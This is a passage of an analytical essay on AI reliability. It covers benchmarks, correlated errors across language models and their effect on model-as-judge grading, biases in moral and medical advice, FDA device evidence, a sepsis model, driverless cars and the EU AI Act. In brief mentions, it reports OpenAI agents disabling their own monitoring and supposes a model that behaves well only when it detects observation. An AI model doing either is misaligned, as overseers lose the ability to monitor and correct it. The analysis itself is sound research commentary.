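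Two other recent tests cover what people can easily see. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about what images and videos imply, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People got 93.1 per cent right, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 per cent. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that three people had answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. GPT-6 Astra again did best, solving 65.6 per cent of the 2,876 questions at least once in three tries, but no model solved more than 27.5 per cent of the counting questions.

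GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8 per cent on Humanity's First Exam in one try, so the apparent gap between the model and people depends heavily on which questions researchers choose. The tests are better evidence of where models fail than of how often they will fail in use.

### Errors that language models share

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which limits how many errors a user can catch by asking a second model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

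Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure adapts error consistency to language models. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives every option instead of only its final choice.

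Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this agreement. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and researchers will record a shared error. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their recorded errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that faulty questions or labels caused most of the recorded errors on many older tests that models had nearly mastered. But almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test after the researchers had corrected the tests.

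Models also share errors on carefully checked questions. In one family of four prompts in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three produced 11 in total. Guo and colleagues classified the causes of errors on their visual questions. When at least five models failed a question, typically 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause.

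Shared errors matter when developers use one model to grade another, which is cheaper than paying people. Suppose a judge model answers 100 four-option questions, getting 80 right, and marks a second model's answers by comparing them with its own. The second model gets 70 right. Both models are wrong on 15 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, the average that Kim and colleagues found. The judge would then mark nine wrong answers as correct.

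| Result | Questions | The judge marks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | Right |
| Only the second model right | 5 | Wrong |
| Only the judge right | 15 | Wrong |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | Right |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | Wrong |

The judge gives the second model 74 marks instead of 70 and misses nine of its wrong answers. If the model's wrong answers matched the judge's only by chance, the judge would miss five. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that is wrong about a question marks the right answer as an error.

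Goel and colleagues studied language models used to judge whether answers were correct, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model of the same family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate in a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. These are correlations, and the researchers note that proving the cause would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

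A vote among many models does not remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting could not identify which model was right. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99 per cent of questions.

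Job applicants can be rejected everywhere even if employers use different models. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so errors by the models may not explain the whole difference.

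### Biases in advice and judgement

Many questions that people ask language models have no agreed answer, so researchers can't simply count errors. They can instead check whether a detail that should not matter changes the advice, and whether it affects models more than people.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how language models and a representative US sample of 285 people responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In other dilemmas, breaking a moral rule would produce a better result. People often show omission bias in such cases, judging harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The models showed this bias more strongly and usually recommended inaction.

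Cheung and colleagues repeated this result in a second experiment, with 490 people, and found another bias that people did not share. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so the wording could reverse the advice. For example, a model might answer "no" if a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, and also "no" if the nurse asks whether to keep quiet. A nurse who asked only one of these questions would have no reason to suspect the bias.

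The way a question is presented can also distort the comparison with people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' choices. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral preferences do not hold up. Their criticism applies less to the second experiment by Cheung and colleagues, which deliberately varied the wording and still found omission bias.

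Giving people and models exactly the same text does not fully solve this problem. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* did this with ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, but the models sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences and were then told to choose one of the options. A model's answer under that instruction may differ from what it would tell someone who asked for advice.

Similar biases appear in medical advice. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which models making clinical recommendations had many of the biases found in doctors, often to a greater degree. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces such biases to three sources: models learn from text that contains human errors, their design can make the order of information matter, and developers train them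 to please human raters who are biased themselves.

The moral experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o was an exception, which shows that a bias can be absent from one model and present in others of the same period. A developer can also remove a bias without improving the model's advice. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) warn against equating removing a bias with improving advice. A model that told every nurse to keep quiet, however the nurse phrased the question, would be consistent but give bad advice.

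## Systems in use before their failures are known

Robert Geirhos's warning that applications outpace understanding is partly a claim about timing, which can be checked against records from American medicine. Whether the records support it depends on how widely the systems were used, what people tested beforehand, and whether failures appeared later that a reasonable test would have found.

### The evidence behind medical devices

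The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The list does not show how many hospitals use each device. Its oldest entries date from 1995, long before deep networks were common. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA does not consider the list comprehensive.

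Most of these devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This does not require a trial on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every device authorised by early December 2025.

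| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any authorised device | 1,357 | 100% |
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication of the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or something else that is not itself a benefit to patients. An accurate alarm does not help a patient if the doctor ignores it or if treatment would have started anyway. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

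The study's title makes the evidence sound thinner than it is. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trials missing from those summaries. They also did not count accuracy tests on stored images. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition and had records of a clinical study for 505 of 903 devices. More than half of the devices had some clinical evidence, but very few had evidence that patients did better.

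### What hospitals check for themselves

Hospitals can fill part of this gap by testing devices on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, used a 2023 survey to find out how many do this. Healthcare Dive reports that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

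The US health department repeated the survey in 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen from 66 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024 (their 2023 figure differs slightly from Nong's). The table shows what the hospitals using it said about their checks.

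| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, some or a few models | 17% | 11% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, some or a few models | 29% | 17% |
| Monitoring after installation, most or all models | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that checked thoroughly for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year, so hospitals were catching up. Hardly any said they checked nothing. In 2024, 82 per cent had tested at least some models for accuracy, and 15 per cent said they did not know. For bias, 21 per cent did not know. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, so the "don't know" answers suggest that some hospitals have no clear record of what they have tested.

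The figures don't measure the quality of the tests. A hospital could answer "yes" after comparing a few hundred predictions with the outcomes, without breaking the results down by scanner or treatment. The survey covers simple statistical formulas as well as deep networks, and it includes models for tasks such as billing, where a mistake costs money rather than harming patients.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger groups were more likely to test models locally. Among independent hospitals, 37 per cent use predictive AI, compared with 86 per cent of hospitals in a group. This lower use limits how many patients are exposed to untested models, but a small hospital that installs a model may have nobody to test it.

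### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

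*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model's AUC there was 0.63, far below what Epic had advertised. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in the hospital. About 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays in the study involved sepsis, so in 1,000 stays the model would flag 180 patients, including about 22 with sepsis, and miss the other 44 cases.

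*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Each hospital therefore still needed to test the model itself, even if the model had performed well elsewhere.

This model was not a deep network. It was a logistic regression, which calculates the probability of sepsis as

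p = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))),

where each x is a fact about the patient and each b is a fixed weight. Unlike a weight in a deep network, each b has the same effect on the sum for every patient, so an expert who had the list could read the rule directly. Epic kept the model proprietary, and hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a test. Secrecy and missing tests are enough to put a faulty system into wide use, even when its mathematics is simple.

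One suspected fault resembles the shortcuts in X-ray models. The model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A high score after the order may look like a correct prediction in a test without giving the doctor any new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, was the first independent test at several health systems and covered 227,091 patient visits. The table compares the two versions at the study's four health systems, with each version's alert threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

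| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was clearly better. Its AUC was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests, so hospitals that had trusted those figures turned out to be roughly right. When the researchers counted only warnings that came before a doctor had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

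They still could not have set the alarm correctly without local data. Catching 60 per cent of cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases, and the AUC would not have shown the problem. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally.

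### What recalls reveal

A recall is public evidence that a fault surfaced after a device went on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's records and found that 60 of them (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, 182 times in all. Of these recalls, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements. Forty-three per cent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the share for all devices authorised through the 510(k) route.

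Faults that appear so soon might have appeared in a trial. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of authorisation.

The later study by Ren and colleagues makes this link look weaker. In their data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for such differences. They estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of being recalled within a year without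 a clinical study, and a 3.7 per cent chance with one. The ranges of uncertainty, 1.6 to 16.8 per cent and 1.2 to 12.7 per cent, largely overlap.

Many recalls also have little to do with what a network learned. In this study, the most common problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was with how people used them. A confusing screen can cause such a problem even if every prediction is correct.

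Low recall rates are only mildly reassuring, because someone has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can correct it. A cracked sensor is easy to notice, but if a classifier misses untreated collapsed lungs more often than treated ones, each miss looks like an ordinary error, and the pattern appears only when someone sorts the cases by treatment. Few published studies make such comparisons. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only one of those studies gave results by sex.

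### Language models and agents

Hospitals have also adopted generative AI, which writes text or produces images instead of giving a score. In 2024, 31.5 per cent of American hospitals used it within their medical records systems, and a further 24.7 per cent planned to do so within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The hospitals may still be following the rules, since software that drafts a letter or summarises a visit may not count as a medical device. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess such devices before and after they go on sale.

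Outside medicine there is no comparable list of products or survey of users. Researchers have instead recorded what developers disclose. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored the makers of large general-purpose models out of 100 on the information they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because of new questions and newly included companies. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

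A company may run tests it does not publish, so these figures measure what outsiders can know rather than what developers know. But developers do not always understand their own systems. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for some misconduct by its agents, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The company has the weights and the expertise, so lack of access or expertise cannot be the reason it has no explanation.

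### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best evidence that people can use an opaque system safely. The cars use deep networks to interpret data from their cameras and other sensors. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

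This record is large enough to measure injuries but not rarer events such as deaths. If the true rate of deaths is *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*r*. Using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Any deaths would raise the number of miles required.

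An average over many miles can also hide a situation that the cars handle badly. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these failures would not have changed the injury figures. All the cars run similar software, which may be why several made a mistake that one human driver might make and the next avoid.

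Waymo quickly paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. The company could see what its cars were doing and withdraw them from one kind of road without knowing which part of a network was at fault. Hospitals rarely have such control over a diagnostic model. People notice within minutes when a car drives into a closure, but a missed diagnosis may take months to discover, and by then the patient may be at another hospital.

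### Reliability without understanding

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (Alex John London, 2019) argues that doctors have never been required to know how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors have also used harmful treatments because they were misled by theories about how those treatments worked. London concludes that an AI system's demonstrated accuracy matters more than an explanation, but only for the task and conditions in which the system has been shown to be accurate.

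Most AI devices are tested less than the comparison with drugs would require. A new drug normally has to pass controlled trials on patients before it goes on sale, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to any registered trial. Someone who accepts London's argument should therefore object to much of what hospitals now install. A trial of a network also goes out of date sooner than a trial of a drug. Aspirin is chemically the same in every hospital, but a network's inputs change when a hospital buys a new scanner, and its rule can change whenever the vendor retrains it.

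In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma apply computational reliabilism, which bases trust on a good record, to medical AI. They agree with London that a reliable system gives doctors good reason to believe its results, but they hold that this is not enough to justify acting on those results. Even if a system correctly predicts that an operation would give a patient six more months of life, whether to operate still depends on what the patient wants, which the doctor has to consider separately.

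Their position answers an objection about responsibility better than one about unknown failures. A doctor can weigh a patient's wishes against a prediction, but cannot allow for a fault that has never appeared in a test. To guard against such faults, a reliabilist has to rely on the tests covering the conditions of use, and the tests of the first sepsis model did not.

### Models that people can read

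Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that, for important decisions, people should use models whose whole rule they can read. She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary.

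Rudin's main example replaces COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending, with a short list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. Anyone can check its prediction for a particular defendant and easily spot a mistake in the person's record. They can also see that the list treats young men more harshly than young women, and argue about whether a court should allow that.

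*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a dangerous error that researchers found in a model in the 1990s before it hurt anyone. They had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model was made of readable rules, so they could see it had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent those patients home.

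A neural network was the most accurate of the models, but the researchers decided not to use it because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. The mistake would have improved the network's score on a held-out test, because the patients with asthma in the test data had received the same extra care. The researchers could have tested the network by changing only the entry for asthma, but they had a reason to try that only because they had read the rule in the other model.

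Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When many models fit the data about equally well, some are likely to be simple. This is reasonable to expect, though not guaranteed, for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Simple models are harder to find for photographs and X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin points to networks that justify a label by comparing parts of the image with parts of training examples. A doctor can see which parts the network matched, but still has to work out why it matched them.

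The choice for raw images and language is therefore often between an opaque model and a less capable one. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for an important decision when a readable one performs as well, or at least that its makers should report how well readable models do on the same task. The second rule would take little effort to follow, but it would have helped little with the sepsis model, whose contents were secret even though it was a readable type of model.

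### Interpretability and the pace of AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that the most capable models will be opaque and wants researchers to learn to interpret them. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a race between interpretability and AI's growing abilities. Amodei expected methods that could reliably diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was to be able to detect most problems in its models by 2027.

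The race matters most where a record of good behaviour is weak evidence. London's argument assumes that a system behaves in use much as it did in trials. That assumption is safer for a drug like aspirin than for a language model, which can often detect that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it detected observation, more tests of the same kind would not expose the problem, but examining its internal workings might. An X-ray classifier cannot detect that it is being tested, so varied tests on new patients remain the more practical protection.

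Anthropic sells the models that Amodei wants people to understand, so it has a commercial reason to present the problem as solvable. Its own circuit tracing left a large part of each decision unexplained. Planning on a reliable diagnosis by a particular year would therefore be unwise.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets duties according to how much harm a system could do. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. Developers of high-risk systems will have to test them before sale against measures chosen in advance. They will also have to make them transparent enough for users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", in the words of artificialintelligenceact.eu's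 *Article 13*.

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but these duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The dates are now as follows:

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New systems for listed uses, such as hiring, marking exams and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | New systems in products that other EU laws regulate, such as software for robot-assisted surgery |
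| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards are meant to set out how developers can show that a system complies. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Meanwhile, companies can keep selling systems, subject to older laws such as those on product safety and discrimination.

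Other high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, so many could remain outside the rules for years. It is unclear how the exemption applies to retraining, which can change which patients a network gets wrong without changing its design.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The European Commission's *Article 86* text requires the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation does not have to explain how the network reached its output. A bank could meet the duty by truthfully telling an applicant that a credit score was decisive and that missed payments lowered it. The right covers the listed uses but not AI in regulated products, so it would not normally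 apply to an X-ray classifier's diagnosis. It is unclear whether people can rely on the right before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

Data-protection law already gives people a similar right when a computer makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement, and AlgoSoc points out that the new right applies only where the older one does not. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company using a deep network could comply by showing how the result would have changed with different data. But if it relied on an attribution method that misrepresents the network,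 the applicant would receive a clear but wrong explanation and could not easily discover the error.
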